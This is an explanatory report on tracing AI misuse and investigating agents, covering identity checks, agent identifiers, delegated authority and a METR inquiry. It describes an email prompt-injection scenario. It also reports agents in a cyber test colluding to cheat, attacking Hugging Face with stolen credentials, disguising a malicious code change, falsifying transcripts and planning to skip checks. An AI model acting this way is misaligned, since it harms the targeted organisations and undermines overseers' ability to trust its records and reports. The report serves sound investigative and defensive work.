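OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows investigators treating a weak link cautiously. They were studying X accounts that posted ChatGPT-generated criticism of US tariffs. Other X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, repeatedly interacted with the tariff accounts. Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours, and all the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two sets were likely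 part of one network. One account had also shared images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection to that operation.

Even a correct link does not prove misuse. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider can still ban such accounts if its terms exclude their location, but that does not establish harmful use. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, similarly described the distillation campaigns as breaches of the companies' terms of service, and so of contract. A company can enforce its terms without first proving its case in court, so customers whose accounts are linked by mistake depend heavily on the company's own checks and appeals.

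### What identity checks add

A customer whose account was wrongly linked to a group could keep the account by passing an identity check. Anthropic can require a check when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users have to present a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A reseller with thousands of fake identities would struggle to get them all through this process.

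Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to pass an identity check before using its most advanced models through the API. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a reseller would need 20,000 different IDs to verify 20,000 organisations in that time. The rule makes large pools of accounts more expensive, but it does little against an actor who needs only one or two.

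An identity check also shows only that someone with an acceptable ID completed it. That person may have sold the account or may be fronting for someone else. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who tricked people into completing real identity checks for other services and then took over the verified sessions. Nor does a check expose someone using a stolen API key, because the account's owner is a real customer who would pass.

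Everyone who has to take the check loses some privacy, including people flagged by mistake. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic may collect a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page gives a wider range of occasions for the check, including access to certain features and routine integrity checks.

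A company called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal, but says it does not copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. Users have criticised Persona's data retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies. Keeping the images out of Anthropic's systems limits who at Anthropic can see them, but users still have to trust Persona to protect them. Checking only accounts with specific signs of abuse would expose far fewer people than checking everyone, if the links behind those signs are accurate.

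### What companies can learn from each other

One company's identity checks don't reveal an actor's accounts at other companies. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had recently described in a threat report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a likely Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

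An actor may use different models for different jobs. In a case that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps that presented AI characters as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the characters' messages, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid workers and edited profile pictures. Individual conversations looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the apps were deceiving users. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave its findings to the other AI companies, which could then look for the studio's activity on their own services.

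Sharing can also stop actors from moving to the company with the weakest defences. Anthropic observed employees of Zhipu give up on collecting cyber capabilities from Claude Fable and switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

AI companies have a formal channel for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its *Progress Update* gives security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as examples. Sharing these helps members improve their defences but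 does not identify who is behind an account.

The members have since used the arrangement for particular campaigns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help them detect distillation. Anthropic had already said in February that other companies' observations of the same actors supported some of its attributions.

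Six companies still see only part of the traffic. In September 2026, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI warned that Chinese companies were spreading distillation across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which give customers access to many companies' models. MeriTalk reports that the agencies urged US frontier AI companies to expand intelligence sharing across all three kinds of business. Aggregators could be especially useful because they can see one customer's requests to several providers, while each provider sees only the requests it receives.

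Wider sharing would also make mistakes more harmful. If one company wrongly links a customer to an offender and five others act on its warning, the customer could lose access to the models of all six. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing their evidence and how confident they are in it, and by checking a warning against their own records before they ban anyone. They can also share technical indicators, such as the addresses of an actor's servers, without sharing customers' transcripts. Anthropic says it shares identity documents with no one but Persona unless the law requires it, so companies cannot routinely compare passports to find the same person.

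Frontier Model Forum (2026) also warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, because a system designed for both may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. An investigator at another company needs a few precise indicators while the accounts are still active, but a government body may need a fuller description of the harm.

None of these measures covers a model that an actor runs on its own computers, because there is no account to link and no provider to keep a record. The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described teams experimenting with local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI learned about the teams' work because the user asked ChatGPT to help plan the operation against Japan's prime minister and later to edit status reports. Its investigators then searched for a hashtag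 from one report and found matching posts on several websites. If the user had relied only on a local model, OpenAI's records would have contained no lead, and the investigation would have had to start with the people the operation targeted or the social media companies that carried its posts.

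## Tracing an action to a particular agent

One account may run many agents, only one of which has done anything harmful. Suppose a freight company runs 400 agents under a single account to read suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders and send replies. One agent opens an email with hidden instructions, written in white text on a white background, to find the company's customer list and send it to an outside address. The agent follows them, and the provider's monitor flags the outgoing message.

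Suppose a company processes invoices with 400 agents on one account, and someone sends an email that makes one of them misbehave. Banning the account would stop all 400 agents and leave the company unable to process invoices, but it would not affect the sender. If investigators instead trace the email to the agent that read it, the provider can stop only that agent and see that the company is a victim. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a similar attack in which security testers used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's sensitive information.

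Large customers could often have runs hijacked. A company with 400 agents that each complete 50 runs a day makes 20,000 runs daily. If attackers hijack 1 in 100,000 of all runs, the company has about an 18% chance of at least one hijacked run in a day and a 94% chance in two weeks. A provider that banned every account with a hijacked run would ban nearly all customers of this size within a month.

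### The chain of records

Investigators start with the harmful action and work back to whoever gave the order. Suppose the agent that read the email did not send the customer list itself. It started a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of a task, and told it to find the list and send it. A full trace then needs six records:

| Record | What it identifies | Authority to act for the company | Who usually holds it |
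|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The freight company | All company business | Provider |
| API key | The accounts department's software | The department's business | Provider |
| Session | This morning's batch of emails | Using the department's files and email | Company |
| Run | One agent's work on one invoice | Searching those files and sending email | Company |
| Sub-agent | The helper that found the list | Finding and sending one file | Company |
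| Tool call | The message, its attachment and its destination | Sending that file | Company and email service |

Each record has to point to the one above it. Authority should also stay the same or shrink at every step. If A is the set of actions that each level may take, then:

A(organisation) ⊇ A(key) ⊇ A(session) ⊇ A(run) ⊇ A(sub-agent)

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains the set on the right. If a sub-agent can do something its parent could not, someone has forged a permission or set it up badly. In the freight company's case, the permissions may all look correct, because the company let its agents email anyone. The records would then show which agent sent the list and that it had permission, but not why it sent the list.

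The link between parent and sub-agent is especially important here because the sub-agent never saw the supplier's email. Its transcript begins with an instruction to find the customer list and send it to a stranger, so an investigator who had only that transcript could reasonably conclude that the company had ordered the theft.

Records of runs and sub-agents are the hardest for a provider to get, because the customer's software creates the runs and sub-agents. The provider can try to reconstruct a run from its requests, since each request usually begins with the text of the previous one. This method fails when the software shortens the history. It also doesn't connect a sub-agent to its parent, because the sub-agent starts with a new history. However, the sub-agent's first instruction should appear in the parent's output, so the provider may be able to match the two.

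### Identifiers for individual agents

Accounts distinguish between users but not between agents working for the same user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent's run. The ID identifies the system and the instance. It can also include or link to the system's documentation, the system's past incidents, and the IDs of agents that started the instance or that the instance started.

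The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for users, gives each agent an ID and attaches it to the agent's requests to outside services. Those services can check the ID and block only that agent. If several services report the same ID, the deployer can tell that one agent is responsible and shut it down. API keys don't allow this because they don't identify an agent across services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to process IDs, which let an operating system monitor or restrict a single program.

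Chan and colleagues also consider an agent that starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. If the phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls, police can follow the links between IDs to the original agent and its user. Police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the IDs might do no more than save time.

Services can rely on an agent's ID only if attackers cannot alter it, forge a new one or attach someone else's to their own agent. Encrypted connections protect the ID on its way to the service, and a digital signature shows who issued it. The deployer also has to bind the ID to the agent's output, so nobody can copy it onto another agent's messages.

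A harder problem is that deployers cannot always tell where one agent ends and another begins. A customer's software might combine two model sessions into one agent, or a user might paste the contents of one session into another, breaking the link between them. The freight company runs its agents in its own software, so the provider could not assign reliable IDs without the company's help.

### Records of delegated authority

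An agent's ID does not show who authorised it to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to record this by extending two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar app reads someone's flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. The proposal works in four steps:

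1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets a token of its own.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and it can include an address for audit logs.
4. A service checks the tokens before it lets the agent in.

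South and colleagues recommend writing the main limits as rules about resources, such as folders and databases, rather than as instructions in ordinary language. Conventional software can enforce such rules even when someone has tricked the agent. If the freight company had allowed its agents to email only known suppliers, the hijacked agent could not have sent the list, and the attempt would have given investigators an early lead.

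The proposal works best when a person delegates directly to one agent. OAuth was built for that single step, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard for longer chains. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, not all the services that C uses can verify which person started the chain. The freight company's sub-agent is already two steps from a person. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to one possible solution, a specification called Transaction Tokens that would carry details of the authorisation along the chain.

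### Signed web requests

Websites also need to recognise agents whose developers they have never dealt with. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol that does this with cryptographic signatures. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address in them. The website, or a proxy in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

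A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. If all 400 of the freight company's agents signed with the same key, a website could not tell them apart. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that an operator wants to distinguish.

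Signatures can also be weak evidence of what an agent did. The minimum signature covers the website's address but not the page requested or the data sent. Anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can prevent most of this reuse by making each signature cover more of the request.

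The three proposals give different organisations the power to issue and cancel identifiers:

| Identifier | Who issues it | Who checks it | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | Deployer | Services the agent contacts | The deployer shuts down the agent, or services block its ID |
| User and agent tokens | Identity provider | Services that trust the identity provider | The identity provider revokes them |
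| Delegation token | User | Services that trust the identity provider | The user revokes it, or it expires |
| Web Bot Auth key | Agent's operator | Website or its proxy | The operator removes the key, or the website blocks its address |

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. When an operator removes a stolen key, websites continue to accept it until they refresh their stored copy of the operator's keys. In the draft's example, they can keep that copy for a day. An attacker as fast as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who needed about three hours, could finish long before the copy expires.

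### The state of standards

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the three, but it is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, has been working with OpenAI and Amazon to implement it. Akamai distinguishes it from "know your agent" schemes, which aim to identify who is behind an agent and why it is acting.

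Government work is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September for protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and Booth (2026) published design principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But NIST's project on agent identity is still soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come, according to its NCCoE web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

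Intelligence official Doug Cossa says the US government also has no unified system for establishing the identities of its own AI agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). For now, most investigators will have to work with whatever records each company keeps.

### Recognising agents by their behaviour

When an agent has no identifier, investigators can look for patterns in what it does. OpenRouter's seven signals help separate agents from people, but they produce only one score per API key each month. If the freight company's 400 agents shared a key, they would share a score, and one hijacked run would barely change it.

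Websites can use finer detail, such as mouse movements. Akamai built a model that processes a series of mouse events much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. People tend to wander and backtrack, while agents move straight to a target and click. Akamai also found that agents often pause for two to three seconds between mouse events while they work out what to do next.

The people whom Akamai's model mistook for agents tended to visit a page, click one link and leave. Such a short visit gives the model little data. Akamai expects that adding timing data would reduce these mistakes, but someone who clicks once leaves few gaps to measure. *Introducing Precursor* describes a Cloudflare system that tries to avoid this problem by collecting signals throughout a session, because a single movement can look plausible even when the overall pattern does not.

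These methods can help a website tell whether a visitor is an agent, but they are much less useful for identifying which agent it is. All 400 of the freight company's agents use the same software and model, so their timing is probably similar. Agents that send email or run commands directly also leave no mouse movements to study.

Comparing the agents' actions would be more informative. If 399 of them reply only to suppliers and one sends a customer list to a new address, that one is easy to find. Investigators can do this without a formal identifier, as long as they can separate the runs. The comparison is less useful when an attacker has sent the same email to every agent, because the harmful action may then look normal for the group.

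### Intended, hijacked or unprompted

Once investigators have found the run, they need to know why the agent did what it did. The customer may have intended the harm, a third party may have hijacked the agent, or the agent may have acted without anyone telling it to.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer intended the harm | The customer's own instructions ask for it | A thief was using the customer's key |
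| A third party hijacked the agent | The agent reads outside text, changes course and does what the text asks | The customer planted the text |
| The agent acted unprompted | No instruction asks for the action | The logs are incomplete |

Agents often ignore hidden instructions, so finding one in an email does not prove that it hijacked the agent. In the Oxford benchmark, agents obeyed such instructions about two-thirds of the time. Investigators therefore need to see what the agent was doing before it read the email and what changed afterwards. In the freight company's case, the agent was matching an invoice to an order until it read the hidden text. It then started a sub-agent to find the customer list, which had nothing to do with the invoice.

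Investigators could test this explanation by rerunning the task with and without the hidden text, using copies of the company's systems so that no real data gets out. They would need to repeat each version because models do not behave identically every time. If the agent sent the list in 14 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the text almost certainly made the difference. The 20 runs without the text, taken alone, would rule out only sending rates above about 14%, by the method used earlier for random samples.

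A dishonest customer could stage a hijacking by sending instructions to its own agent and then claiming to be a victim. Investigators can check this by looking at who controls the sender's address and who received the stolen data. The freight company lost its own customer list, so it had little to gain from staging an attack. A company whose agents repeatedly followed emailed instructions to attack its competitors would deserve much more suspicion.

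Approval records can also be misleading. If an employee clicked "allow" before the agent sent the list, the company may appear to have intended it. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. If each of the 400 agents asked for approval ten times a day, one employee handling every request would have about seven seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and a click made under those conditions is weak evidence of intent.

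An agent can also cause harm that nobody intended. Ezell and colleagues mention one that had access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that left it unusable. Investigators can conclude that nobody intended the harm only by ruling out the other explanations. This requires more complete records than identifying a hijacking does, because a single web page missing from the records might have contained the instruction that hijacked the agent.

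The agent's written reasoning can help investigators. During one test, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping some of the checks on its code. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising models for such reasoning can teach them to hide the behaviour, so harmless-looking reasoning does not rule out cheating.

### Who is responsible for a hijacked agent

Several parties may have contributed to a hijacking, even though only the attacker intended it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (such as the model's training and the software around it), contextual factors (such as the task and the available tools), and cognitive errors by the agent. All three may be present in the freight company's case. The provider's or the company's software failed to filter out the hidden text, the company allowed its agents to email anyone,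 and the agent mistook part of a supplier's email for an instruction it should follow.

To work out which factors contributed to an incident, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system or access to it, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Public incident databases usually omit the most useful material, such as the agent's reasoning, because it may be sensitive.

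The attacker is to blame for the theft, but the company and the provider may be better placed to prevent a repeat. The company can narrow its agents' permissions the same day, and the provider can look for the same hidden text in other customers' runs. If the company ignored a warning and lost data the same way again, the provider would have a reason to restrict the email access of the company's agents, but it would still have no evidence that the company was misusing the model.

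### Objections to identifying agents

Agent identifiers will do little good while people share their passwords with agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that some customers of US banks have done this, and that the banks are blocking the agents while they explore approved, read-only connections. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's records may show only that the customer logged in. The same thing happens when an employee runs an agent under their own account on a work computer. NIST argues that people will continue to share credentials unless the secure method is also easy to use.

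Identifiers also create new ways to watch people. Chan and colleagues compare them to cookies, because services could record each encounter with the same ID and learn a great deal about a long-running agent's user. Governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an ID, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Meunier and Major recommend that signing keys represent a role or a company instead of an individual.

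A provider could reduce the risk by giving every run a new random ID and keeping the link to the account in its own records. Outside services could then report a harmful run without learning whose it was or recognising the same customer later. The provider's investigators could still connect the runs, but so could anyone who stole its records. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials in settings where agents can do a lot of harm, such as large payments and contact with people. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

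A stolen ID could make an innocent customer look guilty. Chan and colleagues warn that the customer may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed, and they advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Investigators can compare the ID with the other records in the chain. If a website reports a harmful request under the freight company's ID, but none of the company's 400 agents made a matching tool call at that time, someone may have copied the ID.

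Storing the records should not cost much. At 40 tool calls per run, the freight company's agents would make 800,000 calls a day. Basic records of one kilobyte per call would take up less than a gigabyte a day, although full transcripts would need more. Changing the software of every organisation along the chain costs more. Websites also have to use computing time to check signatures, and they may have to wait while they fetch a key they have not seen before. Services that handle both agents and ordinary programs would find it difficult to require an ID, because ordinary programs do not have one.

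Agents that people run on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest giving these users IDs through an automated service like the one that issues security certificates to websites. Honest users might welcome it, since services that require IDs would otherwise shut them out. An attacker could use a false identity or no ID. Web Bot Auth has the same limit, because an operator can abandon one web address and publish keys at another. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, and they caution that an unsigned request is not evidence of wrongdoing.

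Identifiers are more likely to clear the freight company than to expose its attacker. If the attacker used a self-hosted agent to write and send the email, the provider would have no record of the agent's work. Investigators would have to start with the server that sent the email and the address that received the customer list.

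## Using AI to investigate AI agents

An investigator could trace the freight company's stolen customer list by hand, because the theft involved only two agents. When hundreds of agents run for days, nobody can read all their transcripts, so investigators have to give much of the reading to analysis agents, AI agents that read and summarise other agents' work. The most detailed public account of this method comes from an August 2026 inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

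The attack was misbehaviour by agents, not misuse by a customer. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they try to break into practice programs, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. The investigators still had to work out which agents had done what, and why, from far more text than they could read.

In some ways their task was easier than a misuse investigation. OpenAI gave them transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they already knew who had started the agents.

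### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

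The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Semafor compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words per novel and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 30 working years to read them. That estimate may be too low, because Semafor's comparison implies an average of just under a million tokens per transcript, and METR reports that transcripts often ran to many millions.

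The investigators used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits, the records and the model used to analyse them, and it could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but not OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. Because the company under investigation controlled the evidence, the investigators needed an independent way to check whether any of it was missing.

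### How the analysis agents divided the reading

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI's cyber safeguards interfered with the analysis at first, so the company had to give the investigators access without them. It also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for the model to read Semafor's 10,000 novels in about three minutes.

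Analysis agents often worked in a hierarchy. The top agent received a question and divided the work among sub-agents, some of which started sub-agents of their own. The top agent then combined their answers into a report. This makes a huge task manageable, but each level of summary can lose relevant details. If each level keeps 90% of them, three levels keep about 73%.

For the main questions, the investigators used a more uniform procedure. They ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people:

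1. The model read every transcript in pieces short enough to process at once.
2. For each piece, it listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and went back to some of the transcripts for context.
4. The same agent wrote up its conclusions and the most notable examples for the investigators.

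The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches. People could not keep up even with the final step, and they had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches.

Some of the figures from AI analysis are less certain than they look. Analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labeled 97 as wanting access to the scoring system or information about it. METR did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. The figure is good evidence that the motive was common, but nobody knows how many of the 97 labels a careful reader would accept.

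### Tracing messages to their authors

The agents' messages were short and full of abbreviations, so they made little sense on their own. To understand one, investigators needed to know what its author had been doing and how other agents reacted. Analysis agents searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each message, and then for the agents that had read it.

To do this on a large scale, the model went through each piece of transcript and picked out the five most important messages that an agent wrote and the ten most important that it read. It described each message using the surrounding context, and software matched the writers to the readers. A smaller model then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work.

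This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, although the agents had posted only about 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks the method counted some messages twice and included many that agents had tried and failed to post. The investigators could recognise the overcount because they had a separate count from the message board. They also found that the smaller model often confused two kinds of work, and they merged those categories.

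Tracing also helped with attribution. Agents chose the names they signed messages with, and any agent could use another's name. The investigators followed messages back to transcripts and confirmed that a name usually belonged to one agent. They also corrected their own earlier mistake of reading a leading agent's name as a phase of a project.

To put events in order, they had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Analysis agents looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by checking a clock. If an action was step k of n between two known times, t₁ and t₂, its estimated time was:

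t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × k/n

For example, if an agent saw that the time was 12:00 and then, 20 steps later, that it was 12:10, the fifth step gets an estimated time of 12:02:30. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. This test was too easy, because known times tend to cluster together. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be wrong by hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

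### The 100-message check

The investigators used message tracing to measure how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They drew random messages from the board and looked for each one's author in the transcripts. If an author was missing, the transcripts lacked some of the evidence.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No check |
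| 5–6 August | About 285 | Authors found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Authors found for 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, and OpenAI later found six of the 15 authors through a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the check with roughly 300 messages about the attack. It traced a quarter of them and estimated overall coverage at about 30%. Most of the relevant activity was missing from the first two visits.

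OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board's address. The new material added detail and changed the findings. For example, the investigators learned only then that some of the records were unreliable.

In the final check, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. It linked six more to an agent but not to an action, mostly because the transcript had a gap or ended too early. It could not find an author for the remaining message. METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and captured a little over 90% of the activity. One miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, so the estimate of well over 95%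 is reasonable but not a firm minimum.

The check also relied on the kind of agent it was meant to support. The investigators had told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and to try creative methods if it failed. Those instructions reduce missed matches but could encourage false ones, which would make coverage look better than it was. The sample came from a single message board, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board would not have affected the result. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same internal service, but agents also exchanged files elsewhere.

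### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to find anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up but also found some useful examples of conflict between agents.

Other mistakes were harder to spot because the facts were right but the description was misleading. In one case, an agent under investigation used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested the first might have overstated the problem. It pointed out that the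 attacking agent had approval from other agents on the message board, and might have believed it had the code owner's approval too.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This is a serious weakness in misuse cases, where actors make up innocent explanations, as GTG-1002's operators did when they posed as security testers. An analysis agent that accepted their story could describe every step of the attack accurately and still conclude that it was authorised.

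The analysis agents may also have been deceptive. Agents running on the same model had cooperated in the attack, and the transcripts contained many appeals to help other agents. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. In a misuse case, an actor could also plant instructions in a transcript for an analysis agent to obey, like those in the email in the freight company's case. Analysis agents should therefore be able to read evidence but not change it, contact anyone or close a case.

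People were supposed to catch these problems, but the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. METR's investigators checked what they could and accepted much of the rest because they had no time to do otherwise. People can rely too heavily on software even when they know it is inaccurate, as these investigators did.

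Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding what large groups of agents are doing and what their goals are. He also noted that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying. A more capable model might help, but capability varies across tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents could do substantial engineering work but were much weaker at strategic judgment and modelling adversaries, both of which an investigator needs.

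METR judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. It was also less confident in its findings than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. It thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but the reading would have taken decades.

### How far to trust a transcript

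Incomplete transcripts can mislead even an investigator who reads them perfectly. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early, and in others a technical reset had wiped the recent history. METR estimated that resets had removed about 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. In one transcript, the agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages under its own name that it had no memory of sending.

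METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case it found was a small and obvious test. An early search for deception missed these entries. The investigators then searched specifically for tampering and found 96 affected transcripts, but this search missed some cases they already knew about, so the real number is probably higher. More careful falsification would be harder to find.

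The message board could have been altered as well. Agents tried to delete or edit messages, and METR saw no successful attempts. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained much wider access to its systems. METR thought significant changes unlikely but could not rule them out.

A model provider can trust some parts of a transcript more than others. It generates the model's output on its own servers, so it can know exactly what the model wrote, but the results of an agent's actions usually come from the customer's software. If the transcript includes a message that a file transfer succeeded, the provider knows that it received the message but not that the transfer took place. A dishonest customer could send false results to make an attack look like a test or a failed attack look successful.

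The best way to establish what an agent did is to check records kept by the other party, such as the logs of a website it attacked. In the Hugging Face case, the company's records helped show who was responsible. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI system. Together, these matches were much stronger evidence than an agent's account of what it had done.

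### AI triage at Hugging Face and missed warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face investigated the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company already used language models for triage, or sorting security alerts so that staff can concentrate on the serious ones. A pattern across several alerts revealed the break-in.

Hugging Face then had analysis agents read more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. That is plausible, because one person spending 22 seconds on each event would need about 104 hours to read the log once.

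Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands it needed to analyse. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Investigators who may need such a model should choose and test it before an incident, since they won't have time to measure its mistakes during one.

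This case shows how fast AI investigation can be, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. The disclosure does not give the triage system's false positive rate, the number of real attacks it had missed or the share of the agents' conclusions that people checked. The log of 17,000 events was also much smaller than METR's collection of transcripts. Hugging Face mainly needed to know what the attackers had touched, while METR also wanted to know why, which takes more interpretation.

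OpenAI's experience shows that investigators can find the right evidence without understanding what it means. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to that service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders of the response did not recognise the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

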